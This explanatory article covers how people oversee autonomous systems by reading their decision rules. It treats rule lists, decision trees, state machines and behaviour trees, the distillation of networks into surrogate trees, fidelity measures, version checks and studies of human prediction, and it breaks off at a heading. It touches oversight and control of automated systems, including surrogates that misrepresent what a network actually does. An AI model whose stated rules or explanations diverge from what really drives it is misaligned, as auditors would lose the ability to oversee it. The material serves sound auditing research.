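# Human oversight by reading an autonomous system's decision rules, and its limits

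## What it means to inspect a system's decision rules

A person can oversee an autonomous system by reading the rules it uses to choose its actions and working out what it will do, why it acted as it did, or what should change. This method suits only systems whose rules people can follow, such as a list of if-then statements or a short program. Some drones, industrial robots and data-centre schedulers have rules like these.

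In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster define autonomous systems as ones that "decide for themselves what to do and when to do it". People use them in places that humans cannot reach or would not survive, and for work that is too long, too repetitive or too fast for a human. "Decide" in this definition need only mean that the machine computes a choice without waiting for a person. The system's decision logic is the part that turns inputs and stored information into a choice of action. The system's policy is the mapping from every situation it could meet to the action it would choose.

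Decision logic is usually only one part of an autonomous system. Fisher and colleagues describe a common layered design. Motors and sensors are at the bottom, with continuous control above them, such as an autopilot holding a course. At the top, a decision-maker picks the destination and steps in again only when something unexpected happens. Inspection means reading that top layer, rather than watching the machine's behaviour or testing it.

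What a reader needs to learn from a system's decision rules depends on the reader's role. The operator supervises the system in use, the engineer can change its rules, and the auditor judges it from outside, either before release or after something has gone wrong. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) list more roles in *Interpretable to Whom?*, including the people whom the decisions affect, and note that one person may fill several. They argue that anyone who asks whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom. They say an operator mostly needs an explanation of the current output, and needs the internal workings only to ask the system better questions. Engineers and auditors need to understand both the outputs and the internal workings.

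### A delivery robot with three rules

Take an invented delivery robot that carries parcels along a set route. Its readable rules fit on three lines. The robot runs down the list, over and over, and carries out the first rule whose condition holds:

```
1. obstacle within 2 m   ->  stop
2. battery under 15%     ->  go to the charger
3. otherwise             ->  follow the route
```

A trace is the record of what the system took in, which rule applied and what it did. Here are four entries from one morning:

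| Time | Nearest obstacle | Battery | Rule that applied | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 6.0 m | 16% | 3 | follow the route |
| 10:05 | 1.6 m | 14% | 1 | stop |
| 10:06 | 4.5 m | 14% | 2 | go to the charger |
| 10:31 | 5.0 m | 15% | 3 | follow the route |

At 10:02 nothing is near and the battery is not yet under 15%, so the robot reaches the last rule and follows its route. At 10:05 a bicycle is 1.6 m ahead and the battery has dropped to 14%. Both the obstacle rule and the battery rule apply, and the robot stops because the obstacle rule comes first. When somebody moves the bicycle, the robot heads for the charger. At 10:31 the battery is at 15%, so the battery rule no longer applies and the robot drives off again. It will be back at the charger in a few minutes, and it will repeat this all day. The robot is following its rules correctly, but they include no record that it has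 begun to charge.

The trace also shows that a rule's meaning depends on its place in the list. The battery rule applies only when the battery is under 15% and no obstacle is within 2 m, but its own line mentions only the battery. If the top two lines were swapped, a robot with a low battery would drive at whatever was in front of it. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation*, an industry standard for writing decisions as tables, permits first-match tables but advises against them as "hard to validate manually" because their meaning depends on rule order. The standard's default is a table in which no two rows can match the same input. In such a table, the robot's second row would state both conditions, and a reader could understand each row without checking the others.

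Real rule sets also settle such conflicts in other ways. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, from the drone autopilot software PX4, publicly describes what a drone does when its battery runs low, its radio link drops or it strays past a boundary. If several rules trigger together, the drone takes the most severe action, whatever their order. For most failsafes, it first holds its position for a set number of seconds, which gives the operator time to notice and override. PX4 also has a kind of memory that the delivery robot lacks. Once the drone has turned for home because its remaining flight time is short, it does not turn back if the estimate improves on the way.

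### The main readable forms

The robot's list is of a kind that Nilsson developed for mobile robots in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*. Nilsson's program for driving to a place also has three lines: if the robot is there, it does nothing; if it faces the place, it moves; otherwise, it rotates. The robot evaluates the conditions continuously, so an action lasts only as long as its condition remains the first true one in the list. Nilsson calls a list complete if at least one condition holds in every situation, which a catch-all last line guarantees.

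A decision tree puts the same policy as a series of questions:

```
obstacle within 2 m?
   yes: stop
   no:  battery under 15%?
           yes: go to the charger
           no:  follow the route
```

Each question in a decision tree splits the possible situations in two, and each end point (a leaf) names an action. The branching shows the half of the battery condition that the list left implicit. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews efforts to explain policies that a machine has learned by trial and reward. Among the 88 works it covers that put a policy in readable form, decision trees are the most common form. In 34 of the 88, however, the readable version is a surrogate, which imitates an opaque policy that still chooses the system's actions.

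State machines add memory. The system is always in one named state, and each state has its own action and its own conditions for leaving. Leaving obstacles aside, two states are enough to cure the robot's shuttling:

```
DELIVERING   follow the route     battery under 15%  ->  CHARGING
CHARGING     go to the charger    battery over 90%   ->  DELIVERING
```

At 50% battery this robot may be doing either thing, so the reader has to know its state as well as its inputs. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) notes that state machines have long been the standard way to write a policy for industrial robots. But they become unwieldy as they grow. If the machine must be able to move from any of n states to any other, the engineer has to write n(n − 1) transitions, which is six for three states and ninety for ten. *Behavior Trees in Robotics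 and AI* (2017), a textbook, compares these transitions to the "goto" statement of early programming languages, which sends a program elsewhere with no way back. An engineer who removes a state must also revise every transition that led to it.

Behaviour trees came out of computer games as an answer to that problem. For the delivery robot:

```
Fallback
   Sequence:  obstacle within 2 m?   stop
   Sequence:  battery under 15%?     go to the charger
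   follow the route
```

The top of the tree sends down a signal, called a "tick", at a fixed frequency. Every node that receives it returns Success, Failure or Running. A Sequence ticks its children in order and stops at the first Failure. A Fallback tries each child in order until one returns Success or Running. If no obstacle is near, the obstacle check in the upper Sequence returns Failure and the tick passes to the battery branch. An engineer can remove or add a branch without reconnecting the others. Nav2, a widely used package for robot navigation, runs on behaviour trees. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) notes a practical difference for inspectors: the leading behaviour-tree library keeps its trees in separate text files, whereas most state-machine packages for robots define states and transitions within the program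 code.

An agent program states its rules in terms of goals and beliefs. In the notation that Fisher and colleagues use, a plan for the robot might run:

```
Goal(deliver) : Belief(battery_low), Belief(not obstacle_near)
    <- Goal(at_charger), Action(charge), +Belief(charged)
```

If the robot has the goal of delivering, and its store of information contains "battery low" and no nearby obstacle, it adopts the goal of being at the charger, charges, and records that it has charged. An entry in that store is called a "belief", and it may be false. These languages also let the program switch between goals and plans as it runs, so a reader has to follow the switching as well as the plans.

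A neural network has no comparable rules to read. It multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this through several layers. A small network for the delivery robot, with two inputs, two inner layers of 64 units and one output for each action, has 4,547 learned numbers. An auditor could print them all and recompute any choice by hand. But no single number stands for 2 m or 15%, so the auditor could not point to one as the reason for a choice. The difference is partly one of size. Saulières describes a learned policy made entirely of logical clauses, which are readable, but it needs so many of them that it becomes harder to interpret.

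### Predicting, diagnosing and correcting

People read decision rules to do three different jobs, and being good at one does not guarantee being good at the others.

To predict a system's behaviour, a reader takes a situation and works out what action the rules will produce. The rules' simulatability is how well a person can do this from the rules and a given input. For a single step, the reader needs the exact order of the rules, the exact thresholds and the system's current state. For several steps, the reader must also work out how each action changes the next set of inputs. Most people would mispredict the shuttling robot at this stage, because every line of its rules looks sensible. The reader also needs to know the system's settings. For example, PX4's rule for flying home in good time depends on an estimate of remaining flight time. The battery's capacity is not entered by default,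 and until someone enters it, a drone that measures its own battery has no such estimate, so the rule never triggers and gives no warning.

In diagnosis, the reader knows the action and wants to find its cause, usually by asking why the system did one thing and not another. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff distinguishes this why-not question, where the reader knows the outcomes and wants to know what made the difference, from a what-if question, where the reader proposes a change and wants to know the outcome. Answering a why-not question requires a trace as well as the rules. For a rule-based component, Winikoff thinks the trace would have to include the facts that the system took to be true when it chose the rule. In Winikoff's invented case, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The investigator first learns that the car could not brake because another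 was close behind, and only after further questions that the image software had failed to recognise a person carrying packages. The cause lay outside the rules, and the investigator needed a record from another component to find it. Auditors may also want to replay the event with altered inputs, but Tomsett and colleagues point out that this works only if the system still responds as it did at the time.

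Correcting the rules is the hardest task for the reader, who must know what the system should have done and predict what a new rule will do in every other situation. Raising the robot's battery threshold from 15% to 30% doesn't fix the fault, because the robot will then leave the charger at 30%. Adding the line "at the charger and battery under 90%: stay" fixes it, provided the engineer puts the line above "otherwise"; below that, it would never apply. The new line will also stop a robot at 60% whose route passes the charger. An operator or an auditor may spot the fault and propose a fix, but only the engineer can make the change.

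### Testing, model checking and monitoring

Testing is another way to check a system. It means running all or part of the system on chosen inputs and comparing the result with what should happen, so it covers only the cases that somebody thought to try. PX4's *Failsafe Simulation* lets anyone run such tests in a web browser, with the same code that runs on the drone, so a reader can check a prediction within seconds.

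Model checking is a computer search through every state that a formal model of the system can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated requirement. If the search finds one, it returns the sequence of events that led there, called a counterexample. The delivery robot's readings reduce to two yes-or-no facts, obstacle near and battery low, and in all four combinations the robot obeys the requirement "never drive with an obstacle within 2 m". The requirement "a robot with a low battery eventually reaches the charger" fails. In the counterexample, an obstacle never goes away, and the robot waits in front of it until its battery is flat. Fisher and colleagues found a fault of this sort in an agent program for a satellite. If an order to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was correcting its path, the program could try to go to two places at once. Their proofs cover what the program chooses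 given its beliefs, so a false belief can still lead to harm.

Monitoring in use, or runtime verification, checks a system against its requirements while the system runs. It needs no model of the world because it observes what actually happens, but it can report a violation only when one occurs or is about to occur.

### Why readable rules attract people who want oversight

Companies have their own reasons to like rules they can read. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announces a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. The system wrote a short scheduling rule that people can read and that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Besides its performance, the company values the rule's "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment".

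Readable decision rules have further advantages for oversight. Given the inputs and the stored state, nothing outside the text affects the system's choice. The text also stays the same unless an engineer edits it, whereas a system that keeps learning may have changed since it made the decision under review. People who cannot program can also challenge the rules. A parent can object that 2 m is too little on a pavement outside a school, and the engineer has to answer on the merits. Fisher and colleagues turned three of Britain's Rules of the Air into logical requirements for an unmanned aircraft, including the duty to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on. They noted that this process can also reveal inconsistencies in the rules, which human pilots had already been following.

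## Checking that the readable rules are the ones that act

All these advantages depend on the reader having the rules that actually determine the system's actions. An inspection should check this first, because otherwise the reader may spend days studying the wrong text.

Some machines execute their readable rules directly, as the delivery robot does. In other systems, engineers train a neural network, fit readable rules to its behaviour and then replace the network with the rules. They can also fit the rules but keep using the network to control the system, so the rules are only a surrogate. A printed decision tree looks the same in all three cases, and a supplier who says that a product "uses a decision tree" could mean any of them.

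An engineer can find out on a test bench whether the readable rules control the delivery robot by changing one of them. If they do, raising the obstacle distance from 2 m to 5 m makes the robot stop for a box 4 m away, but if a network controls the robot, it drives on as before. Some systems use rules for obstacles and a network for choosing the route, so the engineer has to repeat the test for each rule that matters.

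### Rules that the machine executes

When the machine does execute the rules, the auditor still has to confirm that the installed version is the one under review. A matching version number is weak evidence, since an engineer can edit a file and forget to change its number. Comparing hashes of the installed and reviewed files is better. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. If the machine runs a compiled program (one translated into machine code), the installed file will not match the readable text, so the engineer has to compile the reviewed text with the same tools and compare the result with the installed file. In a fleet, somebody has to check every robot, because an update may have reached only some of them.

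The settings need a separate check, because rules often take their numbers from another file. In the robot's program, the battery rule might read "battery under LOW_LIMIT", with 15% as the default and a higher figure on robots that work in the cold. The auditor should read these values from the running machine rather than rely on the manual. A missing setting can also disable a rule whose text is intact. The PX4 drone's flight-time rule, for example, cannot trigger until somebody enters the battery's capacity. Units matter too, because an obstacle threshold of "2" means 61 cm if the distance sensor reports feet. The exact wording of a threshold also matters, because "under 15%" and "15% or less" give different actions when a gauge that shows whole numbers reads 15%.

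The auditor can then replay the logged inputs through the reviewed rules and compare the resulting actions with those in the trace. The delivery robot's three rules reproduce all four actions in its trace, but so would other rules. The robot stopped for an obstacle at 1.6 m and did not stop for one at 4.5 m, so a robot with its obstacle distance set to 4 m would have left the same trace. The battery setting is much better confirmed, because the robot left for the charger at 14% and drove on at 15%. The entry at 10:05, when both conditions held and the robot stopped, confirms the order of the top two rules. To check the obstacle distance, the engineer has to give the installed program invented inputs on either side of it, such as 1.9 m and 2.1 m.

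Replaying a system with memory also requires its starting state. If a log of the two-state robot begins at 50% battery, the auditor cannot tell from the inputs whether the robot was delivering or charging. The auditor can replay the log from both states, and the two replays will match from the point where the battery first drops under 15% or rises over 90%.

Even a single mismatch between the rules and the machine's behavior is worth investigating. The machine may have been running another version of the rules, the log may lack an input, or a lower layer may have overridden the choice. To catch an override, the auditor needs a record of the commands that reached the motors. The program must also record the trace as it runs. A language model's account of why it acted doesn't qualify, because the model composes it when somebody asks.

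### From a network to a tree

Distillation is the usual way to get readable rules from a network. An engineer runs the network on its task, records each situation and the network's action, and has a program fit a decision tree to the record. The program tests many questions, such as "obstacle within 1 m?" and "obstacle within 2 m?", and keeps the one that best separates the situations by action. This question splits the situations into two groups, and the program repeats the process within each, stopping when a group contains almost only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. Nobody has to label the situations by hand, because the recorded actions serve as the labels.

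Half of the 34 surrogates in the survey by Saulières are decision trees. Most give an action at each leaf, but two estimate how much reward each action would bring. Researchers have also distilled networks into short programs, and into state machines when the network had a memory.

A weakness of the basic recipe is that the record contains only situations the network got into. A tree that takes over will make mistakes, and the first may lead to a situation the network never got into. The tree has no examples of what to do there, so it is likely to make another mistake.

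VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, is the best-known early method for dealing with this. It lets the tree act, records the situations the tree reaches, and labels each one with the action the network would have taken. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree and repeats the process. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best. VIPER gives more weight to situations where a bad choice would do more harm, measured by the gap between the network's estimates for the best and worst actions. The aim was verification, because a computer can prove things about a tree that would be much harder to prove about a network.

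Such a proof covers only the tree. If engineers install the tree and remove the network, the proof applies to the system in use, and the auditor can check the version, settings and thresholds as for any other rules. The network's test results do not apply to the tree, however, because the tree is a different policy. If the network still makes the decisions, the proof guarantees nothing about the system, and anything a reader finds in the tree is a hypothesis to test on the network. Editing the tree in that case changes the description of the system but not its behavior.

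### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of situations in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write it as:

```
F = (1/|S|) × Σ 1{ π_interp(s) = π_orig(s) }
```

Here S is the set of situations compared, and |S| is the number of situations in it. The term in braces is 1 if the readable policy and the original choose the same action in situation s, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every situation in S.

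A surrogate with high fidelity per decision can still diverge from the network often. Suppose a surrogate has 99% fidelity and its errors are independent of one another. Its chance of matching the network on 200 decisions in a row is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A robot that decides once a second makes 200 decisions in less than three and a half minutes. To have a 95% chance of matching on all 200, the surrogate would need a fidelity of about 99.974%, or one error in roughly 3,900 decisions.

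Real errors are rarely independent and tend to cluster in situations the surrogate handles badly. It may match the network all morning, then be wrong repeatedly while a pram is in the way. With clustering, more than 13% of runs have no divergence, but the bad runs contain more errors.

Average fidelity can also be high when the surrogate is missing an important rule. Suppose a network has learned to drive the delivery robot exactly as its three rules do, and an obstacle is near in 1% of the recorded situations. A surrogate without the obstacle rule can still score 99%. An auditor should ask for fidelity separately for each action, and for the situations in which a wrong prediction would do harm. The auditor should also ask where S came from. If all the situations come from the network's ordinary runs, the score doesn't measure how well the surrogate matches the network in unusual ones.

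### ReShap and its predecessors

ReShap grew out of SILVER, a method that Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025. SILVER starts from Shapley values, which divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs. Suppose a network gives "stop" a probability of 0.1 with neither the obstacle distance nor the battery level as input, 0.7 with only the distance, 0.2 with only the battery level, and 0.9 with both. Adding the distance raises the probability by 0.6 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The battery level's Shapley value is 0.15, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.8.

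SILVER uses Shapley values to find situations on the border between two actions, and fits a linear equation to those situations. It infers the action for each border situation from the distances between groups of Shapley values. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, point out that this inference fails with more than two actions, because a situation may lie near several groups. Their method instead labels each border situation with the action the network outputs. It still uses only one border situation for each pair of actions, or 36 for the nine actions of the video game Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the eighteen of Road Runner.

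ReShap fits its surrogates to everything the network did in its recorded runs, instead of to the border situations. It still computes Shapley values, but only to show which inputs mattered. Qian and colleagues tested it on the same two games and on LunarLander, a simulated landing with four engine commands. They trained networks with three standard algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C), ran each network for 1,000 episodes and fitted three kinds of surrogate: decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number.

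The table gives each surrogate's return, the total reward it earned when it acted in the network's place, as a percentage of the network's own:

| Task and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
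| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it treats the numbers that label the actions as quantities. In LunarLander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If similar situations sometimes require the left engine and sometimes the right, the equation averages 1 and 3 to get 2, which fires the main engine.

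The table leaves out A2C for the two video games because each network chose the same action every time. The Ms. Pac-Man network took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded situations, so a "tree" with a single leaf agrees with it perfectly. The same effect inflates fidelity in less extreme cases. If the delivery robot follows its route 95% of the time, the one-line surrogate "follow the route" has 95% fidelity. An auditor should give credit for a fidelity figure only if it is well above what always choosing the most common action would score.

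In LunarLander with DQN, the model with higher fidelity earned the lower return. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of situations and logistic regression in 73.0%, but the tree earned 45.6% of the network's return and logistic regression earned 198.4%. Qian and Zhao had already found the same pattern in the video games. One of their logistic regressions matched its network in 82.9% of situations but played badly, while a tree that matched in only 54.7% outscored the network it imitated.

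One likely reason for the LunarLander tree's poor return is that ReShap records only the network's own runs, whereas VIPER also has the network correct the tree in situations that the tree itself has reached. Logistic regression's high score is less impressive than it looks, because the DQN network was one of the weaker agents and even twice its score may be low.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That order suits rules that will replace the network, but it should be reversed for rules used to oversee a network that stays in control. An operator needs to know what the network will do, including its mistakes, and an equation that earns twice the network's return clearly flies differently. Neither surrogate would be much use for this. If errors were independent, even the tree would match the network through ten decisions in a row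 only about 8% of the time.

Qian and colleagues also measured these fidelity and return scores on the full trees, but the printed trees are cut to three levels of questions, and so at most eight leaves, to fit on the page. The full tree's fidelity score therefore doesn't apply to the printed version. An auditor who receives a simplified diagram should ask for a score measured on that diagram, or for the complete rules.

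### Rules over features that have no meaning to people

A reader may learn very little even from the right tree. In the video games, part of the network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, F1 to F16, and the tree tests those numbers. The PPO tree for Ms. Pac-Man begins with "F13 ≤ 0.81". In a worked example, F13 is 6.81, so the reader takes the right branch. F7 is 0.00, below the next threshold of 1.97, and F11 is 11.71, below 20.08, which leads to action 7. Each step is easy to follow, but the reader still doesn't know whether the player was avoiding a ghost or chasing a fruit.

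Installing this tree would not remove the network either, because part of it would still have to compute F13 from the screen, and that part would stay unreadable. An auditor could confirm the version and every threshold without knowing what would make F13 rise.

Qian and colleagues also had a language model put the tree's decisions into words. For the example, it wrote that F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs, and it called the leaf a "high-certainty scenario" because about 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded situations there had the same action. This is accurate, but the tree already shows it. The explanation never mentions ghosts, fruit or anything else on the screen, though it might reassure a reader who did not notice the omission.

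The LunarLander trees are easier to judge because their inputs are physical quantities. One path fires the main engine after checking that vertical velocity is at most −0.05, the rate of turn is at most 0.02 and vertical velocity is at most −0.1. A reader can see that the craft is falling and that the engine should slow it. With named inputs, people can also object to a rule or notice a system reacting to the wrong thing, as researchers did with a Pong-playing agent that followed its opponent's paddle.

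Some researchers give the tree better inputs before fitting it. Saulières describes a method by Sieusahai and Guzdial that first finds the game's sprites, the small images of characters and objects, and records their positions, which the tree then uses in its rules. The auditor also has to check the sprite finder, but can do so by looking at the screen.

Qian and colleagues gave 50 people Ms. Pac-Man situations and a decision tree, and asked them four questions about which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers, the time taken and a trust rating from 1 to 5. An appendix charts the results, but its text gives no figures for accuracy, time or trust.

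A more serious problem is that the questions were apparently written for an older tree, from Qian and Zhao's earlier paper. They supply values for features 2, 4 and 12, such as 6,909.615, 2,007.798 and 15,111.683. These fit the older tree, which tests feature 12 against 14,173.283, then feature 4 against 2,304.729 and feature 2 against 6,694.608. The ReShap tree starts with feature 13, which the questions leave out, and the thresholds on its worked path run from 0.81 to 20.08. If the questions were written for the older tree, the study can't show how well people read the ReShap tree, and the paper contains the kind of version error that an inspector should look for first.

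Even a perfect score would have shown only that people can predict the tree. Suppose a reader correctly predicts a surrogate's action 95% of the time, and the surrogate matches the network in 78% of situations. If the two kinds of error are unrelated and rarely cancel out, the reader will predict the network correctly about 74% of the time.

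## Predicting from the rules what the system will do

If a system acts on the same rules that people can read, a reader who applies them correctly to a situation knows what the system will do. How well people can do this, called the rules' simulatability, depends on the reader as well as the text. An engineer may correctly predict every action from a program that an operator cannot follow at all. Speed also matters, because an operator who needs a minute to work out a drone's next action will usually be too late to stop it.

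### Working through the rules by hand

A reader traces an input through a decision tree by answering one question after another, and through a first-match list by checking the conditions from the top. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) defines a rule list as a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action. This makes a list simple to lay out but sometimes slow to trace. A balanced tree with 16 end points takes four answers, while a list with the same number can take fifteen.

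With either form, the reader can usually ignore part of the text. If a bicycle is 1.6 m ahead of the delivery robot, the reader can stop at the obstacle rule without checking the battery level.

With a weighted formula, the reader has to use every input every time. The reader multiplies each input by a fixed number (its coefficient), adds up the results and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold.

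### A scheduling rule with five coefficients

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, had a computer search for short programs that schedule work in a factory. Each job is a fixed series of operations on different machines, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Whenever the factory has to choose the next job, the program picks one of several rules of thumb that factories already use. This is one of the programs:

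```
if  1.00 + 0.79 LD - 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO - 0.84 JD - 1.84 ST > 0:        MWR
else if  -1.11 - 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO - 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:  LOR
else:                                                                  SPT
```

MWR takes the job with the most processing time left, LOR the job with the fewest operations left, and SPT the job whose next operation is shortest. AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. The other three inputs measure how much the machines' workloads (LD), the jobs' remaining times (JD) and the lengths of the remaining operations (ST) vary. Each is the largest value minus the smallest, divided by the largest. If the longest job has 40 minutes left and the shortest has 20, JD is 0.5.

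Suppose that five of ten machines are free, a tenth of the operations are available, LD is 0.4, JD is 0.5 and ST is 0.9. The MWR total is

```
1.00 + 0.316 - 0.42 + 0.12 - 0.42 - 1.656 = -1.06
```

so the program does not choose MWR. The LOR total is

```
-1.11 - 0.096 + 0.83 + 0.135 - 0.99 + 1.314 = 0.083
```

so it chooses LOR. If the shortest job had 18 minutes left instead of 20 and nothing else changed, JD would be 0.55, the LOR total would fall to −0.016 and the program would choose SPT.

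Anyone with a calculator can check the program's calculations, and in that sense the program is readable. But one decision can take ten multiplications and ten additions, after the reader has worked out the five inputs. The reader must then apply the chosen rule of thumb to the list of jobs to find which goes next. A problem with 100 jobs and 20 machines has 2,000 operations to schedule, too many for anyone to work through in their head.

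A reader can still learn from the signs that a high ST lowers the MWR total and raises the LOR total. Hu and colleagues conclude that the program favours MWR when operations are available and their lengths are similar. This is only a tendency and can give the wrong answer in a particular case. With ST at zero, AM at 0.8, JD at 0.9, LD at 0.2 and AO at 0.1, the MWR total is −0.15, and the program rejects MWR although the operations are all equally long.

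On problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the learned programs' schedules were on average 1.02% longer than the best known ones, compared with 8.31% for the best single rule of thumb. Hu and colleagues limited the programs to four levels because people find large ones hard to understand, but they left tests with human readers to future work. They also trained a separate program for each problem, so a factory that followed their procedure would have to read new coefficients for each one.

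### How well people predict

Silva and colleagues tested readers on cart pole, a task in which a computer keeps a pole upright by pushing its cart left or right. They gave 15 people a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network they had simplified so that people could calculate its output by hand. For each, participants worked out the action in five situations.

Participants finished faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more usable and interpretable than the network. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. Silva and colleagues analysed ratings and times but not the share of correct predictions, so their results leave the same gap as those of the ReShap reading study.

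In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) measured how accurately people could predict a simulated car's actions. They recruited 231 people online and showed each a one-minute video of the car in highway traffic. Participants then watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. Afterward, they repeated the tasks with a description of the car's policy in front of them. Each participant received the description in one of four formats: a decision tree, text, simplified and indented text, or a program made of if-else statements.

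People predicted most accurately with the tree, on average. The researchers estimated that people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the ordinary text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and one called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

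The ranking of the formats depended on people's experience with computing. Those with little experience predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, on a score that gave more weight to confident answers. The format that works best for engineers may therefore work poorly for operators.

Asking operators which format they like is no substitute for testing them. Their opinions may also depend on how the machine has performed recently. Half of Tambwekar's participants saw the car finish in the opening video and half saw it crash, although the same policy drove both cars. Those who saw it finish viewed the explanations more favorably. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) warn in their fuller account of the experiment, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, that explanations people cannot follow may create "a false sense of security".

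### Faulty rules are harder to predict

An inspector also has to predict what rules will do when they contain mistakes. Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues tested this in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), using the if-then rules that people use to connect smart-home devices. They showed 153 people a series of rules, half of which contained a bug. The bugs came from ten classes, covering the order of events, timing, and users' mistaken expectations. For most classes, participants predicted a rule's behaviour less accurately when it had a bug.

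People likely predict what a rule will do from what they think its author meant, which works well only when the rule does what the author intended. A test that uses only sound rules will therefore overstate how well an inspector can predict what faulty ones will do.

The word "if" causes some of the difficulty. The rule "if the battery is under 15%, sound the alarm" could mean that the alarm sounds once, when the battery drops below 15% (an event), or for as long as the battery stays below 15% (a state). Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, found that people interpreted such rules inconsistently. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) reports that their suggestions included using "when" for events and "while" for states. Non-programmers still often confuse events and states, according to Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making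 trigger-action rules more comprehensible*.

Rules that are clear on their own can conflict. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues give the example of two rules with the same trigger, one that locks a door and one that unlocks it. Someone who reads only the locking rule may believe the door is locked. The 447 people they surveyed varied considerably in how well they spotted undesirable patterns in rules.

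### Why good predictors can miss mistakes

An operator who can predict what a system will do may still not notice that the action is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a weighted formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only the price it gave. The formula had two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices.

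In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the two-input formula guessed the model's price most accurately, as the researchers had expected. Those who could see the eight-input formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula, although they could read every coefficient. This is a bad sign for the scheduling program, which has two five-input formulas.

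The experiment ended with a test of error detection, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced this apartment far too high. All the groups that used a model followed it too closely, but people who could see the formula corrected it less than people who could not. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median.

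Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two possible explanations. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. While participants chose their own price, their guess about the model's price was still on the screen. People who knew the formula had correctly guessed a very high price. People who did not know it had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guess was too low but gave them a more sensible starting point for their own price.

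The other explanation was overload: people who were busy with the formula might not have noticed that the apartment was strange. Two further experiments help to separate these explanations:

| What participants did | People | Did seeing the formula reduce correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed the model's price, then gave their own | 1,250 | yes |
| The same, with prices scaled down | 750 | yes |
| Estimated every price before meeting the model | 1,000 | no difference found |
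| Gave a price without guessing the model's, no warning | about 400 | yes |
| The same, with a warning that the apartment was unusual | about 400 | no significant difference |

People who saw the formula still corrected it less when there was no guess on the screen, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. A warning about the unusual layout improved everyone's estimates and removed most of the gap, which fits overload better than anchoring.

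Prediction and error detection also need different information. A person can predict the two-input formula's price from only the number of bathrooms, the floor area and the coefficients, but has to look at the number of bedrooms, which the formula ignores, to see that the price is absurd. Similarly, an operator who knows that nothing is within 2 m of the delivery robot and that its battery is at 60% can correctly predict that it will follow its route. The operator also has to notice that the pavement ahead is wet cement to see that following the route is a mistake.

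The readable formula was very useful to the researchers, who could see that it overvalued extra bathrooms and used this to design the apartments that would fool it. Like an engineer or auditor before release, they had time to study the formula and were looking for its weak points. The participants had a particular case to decide, which is closer to an operator's position. The experiments therefore support inspecting the rules before release more than showing them to an operator during every decision.

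Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the model's, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. The warning has the best evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. But warning people requires a way to recognise unusual cases, and a detector that checks only the inputs in the rules would miss the wet cement.

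### Can these results be applied to trained operators?

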